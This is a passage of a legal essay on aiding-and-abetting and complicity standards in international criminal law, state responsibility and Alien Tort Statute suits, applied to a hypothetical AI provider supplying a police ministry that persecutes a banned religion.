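The judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal set out a test for aiding and abetting in *Furundžija* (1998). Anto Furundžija commanded a Bosnian Croat military police unit. In May 1993 he interrogated a captive woman while another soldier threatened her with a knife, and he kept questioning her while the soldier raped her. The judges held that his presence and questions had aided and abetted the rape. Under their test, the helper must have given practical help, encouragement or moral support that had a substantial effect on the crime, and must have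 known that it assisted the crime. He did not have to share the perpetrator's aim. Nor did he have to know exactly which crime would follow, if he knew that the perpetrator would probably commit one of several and the perpetrator then did so. The judges relied partly on *Tesch*. However, the case was a poor test of a rule for indifferent suppliers, because Furundžija was in the room and in command.

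Momčilo Perišić was much further from the crimes. As chief of staff of the Yugoslav Army from 1993 to 1998, he oversaw a programme that sent weapons, ammunition and fuel to the Bosnian Serb army and paid the salaries of many of its officers. That army besieged Sarajevo, shelling and sniping at civilians, and in 1995 murdered thousands of men and boys from Srebrenica. In 2011 the trial judges sentenced Perišić to 27 years in prison, largely because he had known of the crimes and continued to help the army.

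The tribunal's Appeals Chamber acquitted Perišić in February 2013. By a majority, it held that an accessory's help must be "specifically directed" towards the crimes, a phrase from one of its 1999 judgments. The link between the help and the crimes is usually obvious when the helper is at the scene. Prosecutors must prove it separately when the helper is far away, because the supplies may go to an organisation that acts both lawfully and unlawfully. The Bosnian Serb army was fighting a war as well as committing atrocities, and ordinary ammunition and fuel could be used for either. The majority found no evidence that Perišić had tailored the aid to the crimes.

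Specific direction was formally part of the act of helping, and the mental standard was still knowledge. But two judges in the majority, Theodor Meron and Carmel Agius, wrote separately that specific direction might reasonably belong with the mental element. In practice, a remote supplier who knew his goods would help commit crimes but wanted only the sale would usually be acquitted, as he would under a purpose standard. The two tests can still give different results. A supplier who hoped for a massacre but sent only standard ammunition would meet the purpose standard, yet his shipments alone might not show specific direction.

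Seven months later, the appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected the requirement in the case of Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia. Taylor had sent arms and ammunition to rebels in neighbouring Sierra Leone, often in exchange for diamonds. He had also provided fighters, communications and a guesthouse in Monrovia that the rebels used to transfer arms and diamonds. His lawyers argued that customary law required purpose, and also relied on *Perišić*. The judges surveyed the post-war trials and later cases and concluded that knowledge was enough. They thought that people who dealt innocently with an armed group were already protected, because the help had to have a substantial effect on the crimes themselves and not merely on the war effort. They upheld Taylor's sentence of 50 years.

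Differences in the facts explain part of the disagreement between the two cases. Taylor's judges found that terrorising civilians was the rebels' operational strategy, so supplying arms for the campaign meant supplying them for the crimes. The majority in *Perišić* saw an army that committed crimes while fighting a war. Germany's Federal Court of Justice drew a similar distinction for the bank staff who helped tax evaders, by asking whether the customer's conduct aimed solely at a crime. But Taylor's judges did not rely on this difference in the facts, and held that customary law did not require specific direction for any supplier.

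In January 2014 a different panel of the Yugoslavia tribunal's own Appeals Chamber came to the same conclusion in *Šainović*. The dispute about aiding and abetting concerned General Vladimir Lazarević, whose soldiers had helped drive Kosovo Albanians from their homes in 1999. He had helped plan and support the army's operations, and had kept deploying the soldiers after learning of their crimes. By a majority, the judges said that *Perišić* conflicted with the tribunal's earlier case law and with customary international law, and they upheld Lazarević's conviction for aiding and abetting the expulsions. The Appeals Chamber later refused to reopen Perišić's acquittal. In 2015, however, it ordered a retrial of two Serbian security chiefs whose acquittals had depended on the specific-direction requirement, and a successor court convicted both.

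### What "purpose" means in the Rome Statute

The International Criminal Court, which has operated since 2002, does not have to follow those tribunals. Its treaty, the Rome Statute, defines accessory liability in two provisions. Article 25(3)(c) covers anyone who aids, abets or otherwise assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" its commission. Article 25(3)(d) covers anyone who intentionally contributes in any other way to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or purpose, or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Article 30, which defines intent broadly, sets a default rule that applies "unless otherwise provided".

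On the plain reading of (c), an accessory is liable only if they help in order to make the crime easier. Judges of the court adopted this reading in 2011 in the case of Callixte Mbarushimana, a Rwandan rebel official in Paris, and said that knowledge was not enough. An analysis of the arms trade on Rethinking SLIC, a blog about secondary liability for international crimes, defends this reading partly because (c) does not require the help to have a substantial effect. The Yugoslavia tribunal did require that, along with knowledge, so a stricter mental element in (c) balances its looser rule on the act.

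A trial chamber took a different view in 2016, when it convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba and four associates of offences connected with bribing witnesses. It held that the purpose requirement applies to the accessory's own act of facilitation, not to the principal's crime. For the crime, the chamber applied Article 30, under which it is enough to be aware that the crime will occur in the ordinary course of events. Rethinking SLIC objects that this makes the word "purpose" redundant, because almost everyone who ships weapons does so deliberately and every arms dealer intends the goods to be useful to the buyer. Article 30 also applies only where the treaty provides no other mental element, and (c) provides one. The objection is persuasive on the text, especially since the chamber cited no authority for its distinction.

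The German scholar Thomas Weigend proposed a reading between these two, which Rethinking SLIC illustrates with his example of an arms dealer who supplies a dictator. To be liable, the dealer must have the purpose of facilitating the dictator's use of force and know that the dictator will use it against unarmed civilians, but he need not want that. This resembles the reading of *Rosemond* that requires purpose towards the venture and knowledge of its criminal details. Weigend's reading gives the word "purpose" some effect without protecting a dealer who wants the dictator to win and is indifferent to how.

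David Scheffer, who led the American delegation at the Rome negotiations, has argued for something closer to a knowledge standard. The draft that delegates took to Rome in 1998 still had "intent" and "knowledge" in brackets as alternatives. Delegations were split between the two, and agreed on "purpose" only after they had settled Article 30. Scheffer reads "purpose" as the obvious requirement that an accessory deliberately do something that facilitates a crime, while Article 30 governs the accessory's attitude to the crime itself. He adds that if Article 25(3)(c) required a shared intent, every accessory would be a co-perpetrator and the provision would be redundant.

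The redundancy argument is weaker than the argument from history. A person can want a crime to succeed and still contribute too little to count as a co-perpetrator. The International Criminal Court's *Decision on confirmation of the charges* (2026) concerned Khaled El Hishri, a Libyan accused of running part of a prison in Tripoli. To treat him as a co-perpetrator, the judges looked for joint control over the crimes and for contributions without which the crimes would have happened in a significantly different way. Neither is required of an accessory under (c), even one who shares the principal's aim.

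### The dispute over customary law

Whether (c) records a rule of custom that binds everyone else is a separate question from what it means in the court's own trials, and Scheffer's evidence about custom is stronger. He recalls that the delegates tried to make the definitions of the crimes match customary law, but did not attempt this for (c), which was a compromise between lawyers from different legal systems. He writes that if anyone had claimed at the time that the delegates were codifying custom on aiding and abetting, the others would have laughed.

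Two American law professors opposed the knowledge standard in a case that accused the technology company Cisco of helping Chinese authorities abuse human rights. The claim depended on the Alien Tort Statute, an American law under which foreigners can sue over certain breaches of international law, and the Supreme Court had limited such suits to rules with nearly universal acceptance. *Brief of Law Professors Samuel Estreicher and Michael D. Ramsey* therefore did not need to show that customary international law required purpose, only that a knowledge standard lacked that acceptance. More than 125 states had joined a treaty whose drafters chose "purpose" over "knowledge". The brief argued that a knowledge standard therefore could not be universally accepted, and that the drafters' need to compromise was further evidence that the law was unsettled.

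The brief also argued that the tribunals' judgments should be given less weight. It said that state practice is better evidence of custom than judges' decisions, and that these judges had wide latitude because the tribunals' statutes did not define aiding and abetting. It added that many of the defendants might have been guilty on some other theory. That criticism fits *Furundžija*, where the same judgment convicted the defendant of torture as a co-perpetrator, but it applies less well to Taylor, whose responsibility for most of the crimes depended on the help he gave.

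Estreicher and Ramsey's claim that the drafters were "quite clear" that purpose meant more than knowledge is weaker. The passage they quote as proof comes from a later commentary by the German scholar Kai Ambos, who traced the wording to the *Model Penal Code*. Scheffer attributes the claim about the Code to a single German negotiator, and the official records of the conference do not explain the word "purpose". The brief also relies on (c) without addressing (d), under which knowledge of a group's intention can be enough. An American judge, Harry Pregerson, had made that point about (d) years earlier in a suit against the mining company Rio Tinto.

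Scheffer can be right that the drafters did not write (c) as a statement of custom, and the professors can also be right that states have never unanimously accepted knowledge as sufficient. A court that applies the best-supported rule would probably choose knowledge, because the tribunals that studied custom most closely did so. A court that requires near-unanimity would choose purpose or find no rule. American courts no longer have to decide the question in these suits. *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court held in June 2026 that judges may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute.

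### Recent rulings

The most informative recent judgment on (c) came in July 2025. Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona was a political leader of the Anti-Balaka, militias that attacked Muslim civilians in the Central African Republic in 2013 and 2014. Prosecutors presented him mainly as a co-perpetrator, but the trial chamber convicted him only as an accessory, for financing the militias, helping with logistics and acting as their political representative. It sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

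Heinze (2025) reports in *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona* that the judges followed the *Bemba* reading. They applied the purpose requirement to the facilitation. For the crimes themselves, they held it was enough that Ngaïssona knew of the militias' violent anti-Muslim agenda, and he did not need to know every detail. The defence argued that some of his payments were closer to humanitarian aid than to war finance. The chamber declined to create special protection for such neutral help or to require a minimum amount of assistance. Heinze thinks this makes the rule too broad, and suggests requiring at least that the help increase the risk of the crime. Judge Kovács dissented from parts of the reasoning on Ngaïssona's liability.

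Despite its reasoning, the judgment does not show that the court would convict an indifferent seller. The judges found that Ngaïssona helped for the purpose of facilitating an attack on the capital, Bangui, and knew that the fighters would commit murder and persecution during it. He would also be convicted under Weigend's reading. A harder test would be a merchant who sold the militia fuel at the normal price and didn't care whether it attacked.

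The judgment also shows how strict the court can be about knowledge. The court accepted that fighters had committed sexual violence, but it acquitted Ngaïssona of rape because he had not been virtually certain that rape would occur in the ordinary course of events. Minguet (2025), in *The ICC’s Handling of Sexual Violence in the Yekatom and Ngaïssona Case*, calls this reasoning weak and argues that it overlooks how hard sexual violence is to prove. Under the court's standard, a supplier's strong suspicion may not be enough. The threshold was lower in *Furundžija*, where it was enough to be aware that one of several crimes would probably follow.

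The International Criminal Court's El Hishri decision of July 2026 adds little on the meaning of purpose. The judges found substantial grounds to believe that El Hishri had personally tortured detainees, given orders to guards and handed prisoners over for abuse. They allowed charges under (a), the provision on principals, and under (b), (c) and (d) on the same evidence of intent and knowledge. Since he allegedly committed the same kinds of crime himself, they had no reason to separate wanting the crimes from knowing about them. They did note that the prison may also have had legitimate custodial functions, but a police force that does some lawful work can still be the principal in a crime against humanity.

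### Knowing contributions to a group

For suppliers, (d) may matter more than the argument over (c). Rethinking SLIC points out that prosecutors can avoid the purpose requirement by charging a knowing contribution to a group crime, and predicts that they will do so whenever the evidence of purpose is weak. Most crimes against humanity involve a group, such as a militia or a government ministry.

The court convicted Germain Katanga on this basis in 2014. Katanga led a militia in eastern Congo and helped bring in and distribute the weapons that fighters used to massacre civilians in the village of Bogoro in 2003. The judges found that he knew the fighters intended to attack civilians and that his contribution was significant, but they did not have to find that he wanted the massacre. They acquitted him of rape and sexual slavery because the evidence did not establish that those crimes were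 part of the group's common purpose.

The judges in Mbarushimana's case added the word "significant", which does not appear in (d), because they feared that without it every grocer, landlord and utility company that served a criminal group would be liable once the group's crimes were public knowledge. Later judges have questioned whether the treaty permits such a minimum. This may be the most important open question at the court for a provider of generic services, because a subscription to a general-purpose model can resemble either the grocer's bread or the arms in Katanga's store, depending on how the customer uses it.

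### The executives who supply the police ministry

The court could try the provider's executives and engineers, but not the provider itself. Article 25(1) limits its jurisdiction to natural persons, and convicting an employee would not let it order the company to pay reparations. Normally, the crimes would have to have taken place in a member state or the accused would have to be a citizen of one, so the court could try a German engineer even if the ministry's country had never joined. National authorities would also get the first chance to prosecute.

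Suppose the arrests amount to persecution as a crime against humanity, and the executives know the facts that make them so. In a comparison case, the ministry buys ordinary access to a model instead of the bespoke system, and the executives renew the contract after learning that officials are using the model to sort lists of believers for arrest.

| Rule | Bespoke system | Ordinary access, renewed with knowledge |
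|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and substantial effect (*Furundžija*, *Taylor*, *Šainović*) | Liable | Liable if the model makes a substantial difference to the arrests |
| Specific direction (*Perišić*) | Probably liable, because the system is built to find believers | Probably not liable, because the same service supports lawful police work |
| Article 25(3)(c), plain reading | Liable if they acted to make the persecution easier; the specification is strong evidence | Not liable without further evidence of their aims |
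| Article 25(3)(c), Weigend's reading | Liable if they aimed to help the police find and detain believers | Probably not liable if they aimed only to sell a general tool |
| Article 25(3)(c), *Bemba* reading | Liable | Liable if they meant the service to help the ministry and knew the arrests would follow |
| Article 25(3)(d), knowledge of the group's intention | Liable | Liable, unless the court requires a significant contribution and theirs was slight |

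The executives' wish for revenue would not be a defence under the plain reading of (c) if they had adopted the ministry's goal as the means of earning it. An engineer who tunes the system to miss fewer believers is trying to make it find believers, whatever she thinks of the ban. The plain reading protects her only if a court separates finding them from persecuting them, which is difficult when the specification describes what the police will do with the names. Drosihn's acquittal suggests that a technician with no power over the supply is less likely to be convicted than the executive who approved it, although someone who designs the system contributes more than Drosihn did.

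If executives know that the police will imprison people for their faith but only suspect that the police will torture them, the reasoning in Ngaïssona's case would allow a conviction for persecution or imprisonment and an acquittal for torture. If a credible investigator later reported torture, the executives could also be convicted of it for any maintenance or updates the provider supplied after the report. Rethinking SLIC treats the effect of government approval on an arms executive's liability as a separate unresolved issue, and the same doubt would apply to an AI provider whose own government had licensed its system for export.

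## States that help other states break international law

A government that licenses the police ministry's system for export may itself be breaking international law. The law of state responsibility sets out when a state has breached its obligations and what it must do to make amends. Its general rule on helping another state break international law is Article 16 of the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of independent legal experts. States have not turned the Articles into a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held that Article 16 reflects customary law.

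Under Article 16, a state is responsible if it helps another state commit an internationally wrongful act, knows the circumstances of that act, and would be acting wrongfully if it did the same thing. Unlike an accomplice in criminal law, a state that breaches Article 16 is responsible only for its help, and only to the extent that the help contributed to the wrongful act. Less is at stake than in a criminal trial, which is some reason to accept a less demanding standard of knowledge or intent.

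### Help, a link and a matching obligation

Almost any practical help can count as aid. *Aiding and Assisting* (Moynihan 2016), a guide for governments from the think tank Chatham House, gives the examples of weapons, airbases, satellite phones, export credit guarantees and intelligence about where to find a target. Encouragement does not count, so Article 16 is narrower here than the rule in *Furundžija*, under which moral support was enough. On the traditional view, failing to act does not count either.

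The help must also contribute to the wrong. The Commission's official commentary on the Articles requires the contribution to be significant, though not essential. A later paragraph of the commentary allows for help that contributed "only to a minor degree", but Moynihan thinks the stricter wording should prevail. In her view, a state probably contributes enough if it lets another state's aircraft refuel at its base on the way to an illegal attack that would otherwise be much harder to carry out. The link is probably too remote if a state donates ten jeeps to a city's police and the recipient state then sends jeeps the city no longer needs to a region where its forces are abusing a rebel group. A language model that does a police ministry's routine paperwork, and so frees officers to look for believers, resembles the jeeps, while one that sorts lists of people who attended funerals is more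 like the airbase.

Finally, the helper must owe the same obligation as the principal. A state is not responsible for helping a neighbour break a trade treaty that it never joined itself. But Milanovic (2021) points out in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law* that the obligations need only have the same content. A state can be responsible for assisting inhuman treatment even if it and the principal have joined different treaties that prohibit such treatment. This condition would rarely protect a government that helped the police ministry, because most states have joined human rights treaties that protect religious freedom. Nobody would have to prove a crime against humanity, only that the arrests breached the human rights obligations of the ministry's state.

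### Knowledge in the text, intention in the commentary

Lawyers disagree most about the helper's state of mind. The text of Article 16 requires "knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act". But according to the commentary, the state must give the help "with a view to facilitating the commission of that act", and the relevant officials must have intended to facilitate it. The commentary does not define intention.

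Many scholars think knowledge is enough. Milanovic summarises their case as being that a state should not be able to sell weapons it knows the buyer will use for war crimes, then escape responsibility because its officials had some other purpose. These scholars give the text of Article 16 priority over the commentary because the Commission scrutinises its commentaries less closely. They also point out that the Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone tribunals, applying customary criminal law, required only knowledge to convict individuals of aiding crimes. If Article 16 required more, an official could go to prison for giving help for which his state was not responsible. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) likewise assigns responsibility to those who "knowingly" aid a wrong. While the Commission was still drafting, Gibney and colleagues objected in *Transnational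 State Responsibility for Violations of Human Rights* (1999) that its proposed standard was too high.

Other scholars read the text and the commentary together and conclude that responsibility requires intention. They argue that a knowledge standard would discourage useful cooperation, for example against terrorism, and that states often help partners with poor human rights records, which is hard to reconcile with a customary rule against doing so. But much of that practice involves only general knowledge. A government may know that a partner's police sometimes torture prisoners without knowing that its own help will contribute to torture. A rule that required specific knowledge would still allow most such cooperation.

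The drafting history gives some support to the second group. The United States asked the Commission to make an intent requirement explicit. The Netherlands wanted to hold a state responsible if it "should have known" the circumstances, but the Commission did not adopt that proposal. Most states have never taken a public position on the question.

### How far the two standards converge

Moynihan accepts that Article 16 requires intention but thinks this makes little practical difference. She borrows the broad definition of intent in Article 30 of the Rome Statute. On that definition, a state that is virtually certain the recipient will use its help unlawfully intends to facilitate the wrong, even if it would prefer the recipient to act lawfully.

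She also counts wilful blindness as knowledge, if the state avoided credible evidence of illegality, such as court judgments or reports from independent monitors on the ground. Proof that the state ought to have known is not enough, and a disputed allegation in the press may not be either. Article 16 imposes no duty to investigate, but a government that asks no questions when it has credible evidence of abuse risks a finding of wilful blindness.

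The use of Article 30 is open to challenge, because lawyers dispute how far its definition applies to accessories even under the Rome Statute. The text of Article 16, which mentions only knowledge, better supports Moynihan's conclusion.

Her standard is also harder to meet than the word "knowledge" suggests. She reports that most commentators think the helper must know that the recipient will act illegally, not just know the surrounding facts. If the recipient could achieve its aim lawfully, the helper is not responsible merely because the recipient chose an unlawful method. A government that supplied a crime-mapping system might therefore escape responsibility, but the argument would be much harder to make if the system were for finding members of a banned religion.

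Milanovic reaches a similar result but separates the degrees of fault more carefully. On his reading, any of three states of mind satisfies Article 16. A state has direct intent if it aims to facilitate the wrong, and indirect intent if it is practically certain that its help will do so. His example of indirect intent is a man who blows up a train to kill one passenger, knowing that the others will die but indifferent to their deaths. Wilful blindness also counts, but only if the state would have had indirect intent had it not looked away. If officials refused to open a report on a partner's prisons, for example, their refusal would count only if the report contained evidence that would have made them practically certain that their state's help would facilitate the wrong.

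Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether "intention" should extend this far. Milanovic describes experiments in which people read about someone who pursued one goal while foreseeing a side effect. When they had to choose between "intentional" and "unintentional", most called a harmful side effect intentional but a beneficial one unintentional. When researchers offered more descriptions, people most often chose "knowingly". The answers to the two-option question may therefore have expressed blame more than a belief about what the person was trying to do.

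Sharing intelligence shows why near-certainty is a high threshold. A state that tells a partner where a suspect is living can seldom be sure whether the partner will arrest him lawfully, torture him or bomb the house. Different officials may also hold different pieces of the evidence, as employees of a large company can. An embassy may have reports of torture that the agency passing on the address has never seen. Moynihan treats the state as knowing whatever is known to anyone whose acts count as the state's. Milanovic agrees that rank is irrelevant but looks especially to the people who decide on the help or provide it. This is a fairer test of fault, but it gives agencies a reason not to share reports of abuse.

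The strictest reading takes the commentary literally and requires that the helper aim to make the wrong easier. Nicaragua accused Germany before the International Court of Justice of complicity in genocide and war crimes through its arms exports to Israel. In *Lack of plausibility*, Peters (2024) argued for Germany that complicity requires both knowledge and an intention to facilitate the wrong. She did not define intention, but she pointed out that Germany had repeatedly urged Israel to comply with international law, which is good evidence about Germany's aims. On Moynihan's reading, this urging would not help Germany if its officials were virtually certain that Israel would use particular equipment unlawfully.

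### Srebrenica

The International Court of Justice came close to deciding the question in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). Bosnia accused Serbia of complicity in genocide over the Srebrenica murders of July 1995, because it had supported the Bosnian Serb forces for years, partly through the programme that General Perišić oversaw. Those forces were not a state, so Article 16 did not apply directly, but the Court used it by analogy to interpret the Genocide Convention.

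The Court held that a helper cannot be complicit in genocide unless "at the least" it acted knowingly, which includes being aware that the principal intends to destroy the group. It did not decide whether the helper must also share that intention. Moynihan takes the phrase to mean that actual knowledge is the minimum. James Crawford, who led the Commission's final years of work on the Articles, took it as a sign that Article 16 requires more than knowledge. The simplest explanation is that the Court saw no need to choose, because it found that Serbia lacked even the knowledge. Milanovic recounts that Serbia's aid had at least partly facilitated the genocide, but the Bosnian Serbs had decided on it shortly before carrying it out, and no evidence showed that Serbia was "clearly aware" of it.

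The Court nevertheless found Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide. The duty to prevent arises once a state is aware, or should normally have been aware, of a serious risk of genocide. Serbia should have seen that risk even if it did not know what the Bosnian Serbs had decided, and it did not do what it could to stop them.

In *Equivocal Helpers*, Nolte and Aust (2009) thought the rules on complicity were still too undeveloped to give clear answers in several cases, including Serbia's. That is still a fair description of Article 16. The duty to prevent genocide is clearer, and a state can breach it without knowing that genocide is certain.

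### Duties that begin with a risk

Some rules on war and weapons also require a state to act before it is certain of a wrong. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded in war. Article 1 of each obliges states to "ensure respect" for the conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross interprets this as including a duty to prevent violations by others when there is a foreseeable risk of them. Moynihan explains that if an army systematically uses one kind of weapon to commit violations, a supplier who knows this must stop sending that weapon, even though the army could also use it lawfully.

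Germany disputes the wider interpretation. Peters argued that common Article 1 can at most require a proper risk assessment before an export, because a general ban on military help would stop states from helping a country defend itself. But an assessment would do little if a state could find a grave risk and then ignore it, and the arms-control rules that Peters cited do require states to refuse exports in some cases.

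| Rule | What the state must know or foresee | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 16 | Near-certainty of the wrong, or wilful blindness; on the strictest reading, it must also aim to facilitate the wrong | Withhold the help |
| Complicity in genocide | At least the principal's genocidal intent | Withhold the help |
| Duty to prevent genocide | A serious risk that it knew of or should have known of | Use all means reasonably available to prevent it |
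| Common Article 1, on the Red Cross's reading | A foreseeable risk of violations | Try to prevent them |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | That the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes | Refuse the transfer |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | An overriding risk of serious violations | Refuse the export |
| European Union rules on arms exports | A clear risk that the item might be used in serious violations of the laws of war | Refuse the licence |

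The police ministry is not fighting a war, so most of the rules on armed conflict would not apply to its arrests. However, Milanovic argues that human rights law also has complicity rules based on risk, at least for serious violations. If he is right, a government that licensed the system could be responsible even if it was not nearly certain that the arrests would happen.

Article 41 of the Commission's Articles, another strict rule, forbids states to help maintain a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm. A peremptory norm is a fundamental rule, such as the ban on torture, from which no state may depart. The article does not mention knowledge, because the Commission thought a state could hardly fail to notice such a breach. But the rule applies only to help given after the breach, and it might not be customary law.

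### *Nicaragua v. Germany*

Nicaragua brought its case against Germany on 1 March 2024. It said that Germany had authorised military exports to Israel worth more than €326 million in 2023, over ten times the figure for 2022, and could not have been unaware of how Israel would probably use them in Gaza. Germany replied that the value of new licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. It also said that 98 per cent of the licences since 7 October 2023 were for "other military equipment", a category that includes helmets and communications gear, rather than for weapons of war.

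In *Alleged Breaches of Certain International Obligations* (order of 30 April 2024), the International Court of Justice voted 15–1 against imposing emergency measures on Germany, but it also refused Germany's request to drop the case. The judges reminded all states of their obligations when supplying arms to parties to a conflict, and said that those obligations applied to Germany's exports to Israel. They did not decide whether the exports were lawful or whether Germany was complicit, and they did not discuss what state of mind complicity requires.

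The case has moved slowly since then. Nicaragua filed its full written case in July 2025, according to a timeline in Law for Palestine's *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ* (2026). On 21 October, Germany filed objections to the Court's jurisdiction and to the admissibility of the claims, which suspended the proceedings on the merits (International Court of Justice, 2025). McIntyre (2026) reports in *Schrödinger’s Breach* that the hearings on those objections ended on 10 September 2026. The judges had not ruled on them three weeks later, when Goldmann (2026) discussed the hearings in *Empty Promises*.

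One of the main difficulties is that Israel is not a party to the case. Under the *Monetary Gold* doctrine, the Court should not decide a claim against one state if it would first have to rule on the conduct of another state that has not accepted its jurisdiction. In a pleading published by the German Federal Foreign Office (2024), Germany argued that the judges could not rule on its conduct without first ruling on Israel's. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Complex Relationship* (2024) notes that the Court left open at that stage whether the doctrine applied. Just Security (2025) expected Germany to rely on the doctrine again in its written objections, which were not public. If the Court accepts the argument, Article 16 will be very hard to enforce before it, because complicity always depends on a principal's wrong and the principal will often be absent from the case.

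Nicaragua has also relied on the duty to prevent genocide. At the September hearings, its ambassador said that Germany should have been aware of a "serious risk" (Reuters, 2026). That is close to the test Serbia failed in 2007, and it is easier to satisfy than a test of actual knowledge. Germany suspended arms exports to Israel for a few months in 2025 and then resumed them (van den Berg, 2026). If the case reaches the merits, the judges may have to consider what Germany knew when it suspended exports and when it resumed them.

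### When a company's help becomes a state's

Article 16 binds only states, so an AI provider cannot breach it. The provider's work matters under this law only if the provider's conduct counts as a state's own, or if a state itself helps the police ministry by licensing, financing or supplying the system.

The United Nations edition of the Articles restates the principle that private parties' conduct is not normally attributable to the state. Among the exceptions, Article 5 covers a company that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison. Article 8 covers a company that acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has set a high threshold for control, and neither regulation nor a government shareholding would normally meet it.

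If an intelligence service in the provider's home country instructed the provider to build the system for the police ministry, the engineers' work would count as that country's help, and the country could be responsible under Article 16. An ordinary commercial sale would not have that effect. If the law of the ministry's state empowered the provider to decide whom to arrest, the provider would be exercising police powers, and its decisions would be acts of that state. Article 16 would not make the provider itself liable in either case.

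A state is more likely to be responsible if it licenses the export. Nicaragua argues that Germany's authorisation of exports is aid, and the Court has not decided whether this is right. The argument is plausible, because issuing a licence is a positive act and the sale cannot lawfully go ahead without it. If no licence is needed, the government has only failed to stop the sale, which does not count as aid on the traditional view. A government that extends export controls to AI systems therefore takes on more responsibility for what its companies sell.

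The government may also gain the necessary knowledge from the licence application. If the provider attached the ministry's specification, licensing officials would learn that the police wanted to find members of a banned religion. Moynihan and Milanovic would probably both find the government sufficiently at fault in that case, though on the strictest reading it could answer that it only wanted to support its technology industry. If the ministry had applied for ordinary document software, the officials would not know what the police wanted until later evidence reached them. The fraud ring and the man with the chatbot are not states, so Article 16 does not cover helping them.

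### What AI providers could borrow from arms exporters

Governments have had to develop ways of checking whom they help. The International Court of Justice noted in its 2024 order that the German authorities assess, before granting each licence, whether there is a clear risk that the item would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or grave breaches. The risk depends on the item as well as the buyer, and Peters observed that a batch of helmets might pose none. An AI provider could likewise give more scrutiny to the ministry's request for a system that finds believers than to its request for a translation tool. This method suits a small number of large, identified customers, but a provider with a million self-service accounts cannot investigate each one this way before supplying anything.

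Moynihan recommends that governments also attach conditions to their help, vet and train the recipients, and follow up any risks they have identified. A recipient's assurance is some evidence of how it will behave, but it is weak evidence if the recipient's record contradicts it or nobody can check it. A promise by the police ministry to respect religious freedom would be very weak evidence while the ban remained in force. An API seller could check such a promise against the ministry's requests if it stores them. A supplier that installed the system on the ministry's servers would need a contractual right to inspect the system.

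A supplier must also reconsider its help as evidence of a violation builds. Moynihan argues that the longer a violation continues, the stronger the presumption that the helper knows about it. She adds that ending the help is not an admission that the earlier help was wrongful. If it were, a cautious lawyer might advise a client to carry on. API access is easier to withdraw than a shipment of ammunition or published model weights.

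In 1994 the United States reconsidered giving other governments information that helped them find aircraft suspected of carrying drugs, because some of those governments were prepared to shoot the aircraft down. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Assistance to Countries that Shoot Down Civil Aircraft* (1994) reports that government lawyers provisionally concluded that the aid was probably unlawful. The department then advised agencies to suspend any help that directly and materially supported the shootdowns until it had finished reviewing the law. The lawyers were concerned with American criminal law rather than Article 16, but officials had to decide whether to keep helping, as a provider must when it learns how a customer is using its model. Congress later allowed such help if the President determined, among other things, that the recipient had procedures to protect innocent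 people.

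## Suits against companies that helped governments and armed groups abuse people

If a government breaks international law by licensing the police ministry's system, it owes amends to other states, and the people the police arrest may never receive any. They would probably have to sue for compensation, and a foreign supplier is often easier to sue than the ministry, which can usually claim immunity in another country's courts. Since the 1990s, many victims of abuses abroad have sued companies in the United States, and their suits forced American judges to choose between purpose and knowledge as the test for liability.

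### A law about pirates and ambassadors

Most of those suits relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law covering torts (civil wrongs) that violate international law. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) traces the statute to an assault on a French diplomat in Philadelphia and a New York constable's entry into the Dutch ambassador's house to arrest a servant. Both incidents embarrassed a young country whose national government had no court to offer the victims. The statute then had almost no effect for two centuries, until a federal appeals court in 1980 let a Paraguayan family sue a police official who had tortured their relative to death.

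In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the Alien Tort Statute created no right to sue, but that judges could recognise a few new claims under it. The rule of international law behind a claim had to be about as definite and widely accepted as the eighteenth-century bans on piracy and on attacks against ambassadors, and judges had to think it prudent to allow the claim. A plaintiff who sued a company as an accessory therefore had to show that nearly all nations would hold such a helper responsible. Judges disagreed about whether nations would hold a helper responsible if it knew of the abuse but did not want it.

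### Talisman's airstrips

The Second Circuit's *The Presbyterian Church of Sudan v. Talisman Energy, Inc* (2009) shows how much can depend on whether the test is knowledge or purpose. In October 1998 Talisman, a Canadian oil company, bought a quarter of a consortium that was drilling in southern Sudan during a civil war. State companies from China, Malaysia and Sudan held the rest. Before the purchase, the previous owner's head of security advised Talisman against investing because its help would tip the military balance towards the government. A campaign group warned that soldiers were driving villagers out to clear a buffer zone around the oil fields.

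Talisman went ahead, and the consortium upgraded two airstrips that the Sudanese military used for attacks. One of Talisman's security advisers watched crews load 500-pound bombs onto Antonov aircraft. Consortium staff refuelled military planes, sometimes with the consortium's own fuel. In February 2001 Talisman's chief executive, Jim Buckee, urged the defence minister to show restraint and warned him that people everywhere regarded the bombings as violations of humanitarian law. Six months later, after a missile attack on one of the oil facilities, Buckee dropped his objection to helicopter gunships.

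The judges held that the Sudanese plaintiffs had to show that Talisman gave substantial help and did so for the purpose of facilitating the abuses. They found no evidence of that purpose and ended the case without a trial. A court that required only knowledge could have judged the same evidence very differently.

| Evidence | How the judges treated it under a purpose standard | How a court could treat it under a knowledge standard |
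|---|---|---|
| Roads and airstrips | Remote oil fields need them, and rebel attacks gave the consortium a good reason to work with the army | The consortium kept the airstrips available after learning that bombers used them |
| Refuelling | An employee's angry email suggests that he did not want the military to have the fuel | The email shows that he knew, though the plaintiffs would still have to connect Talisman with the refuelling |
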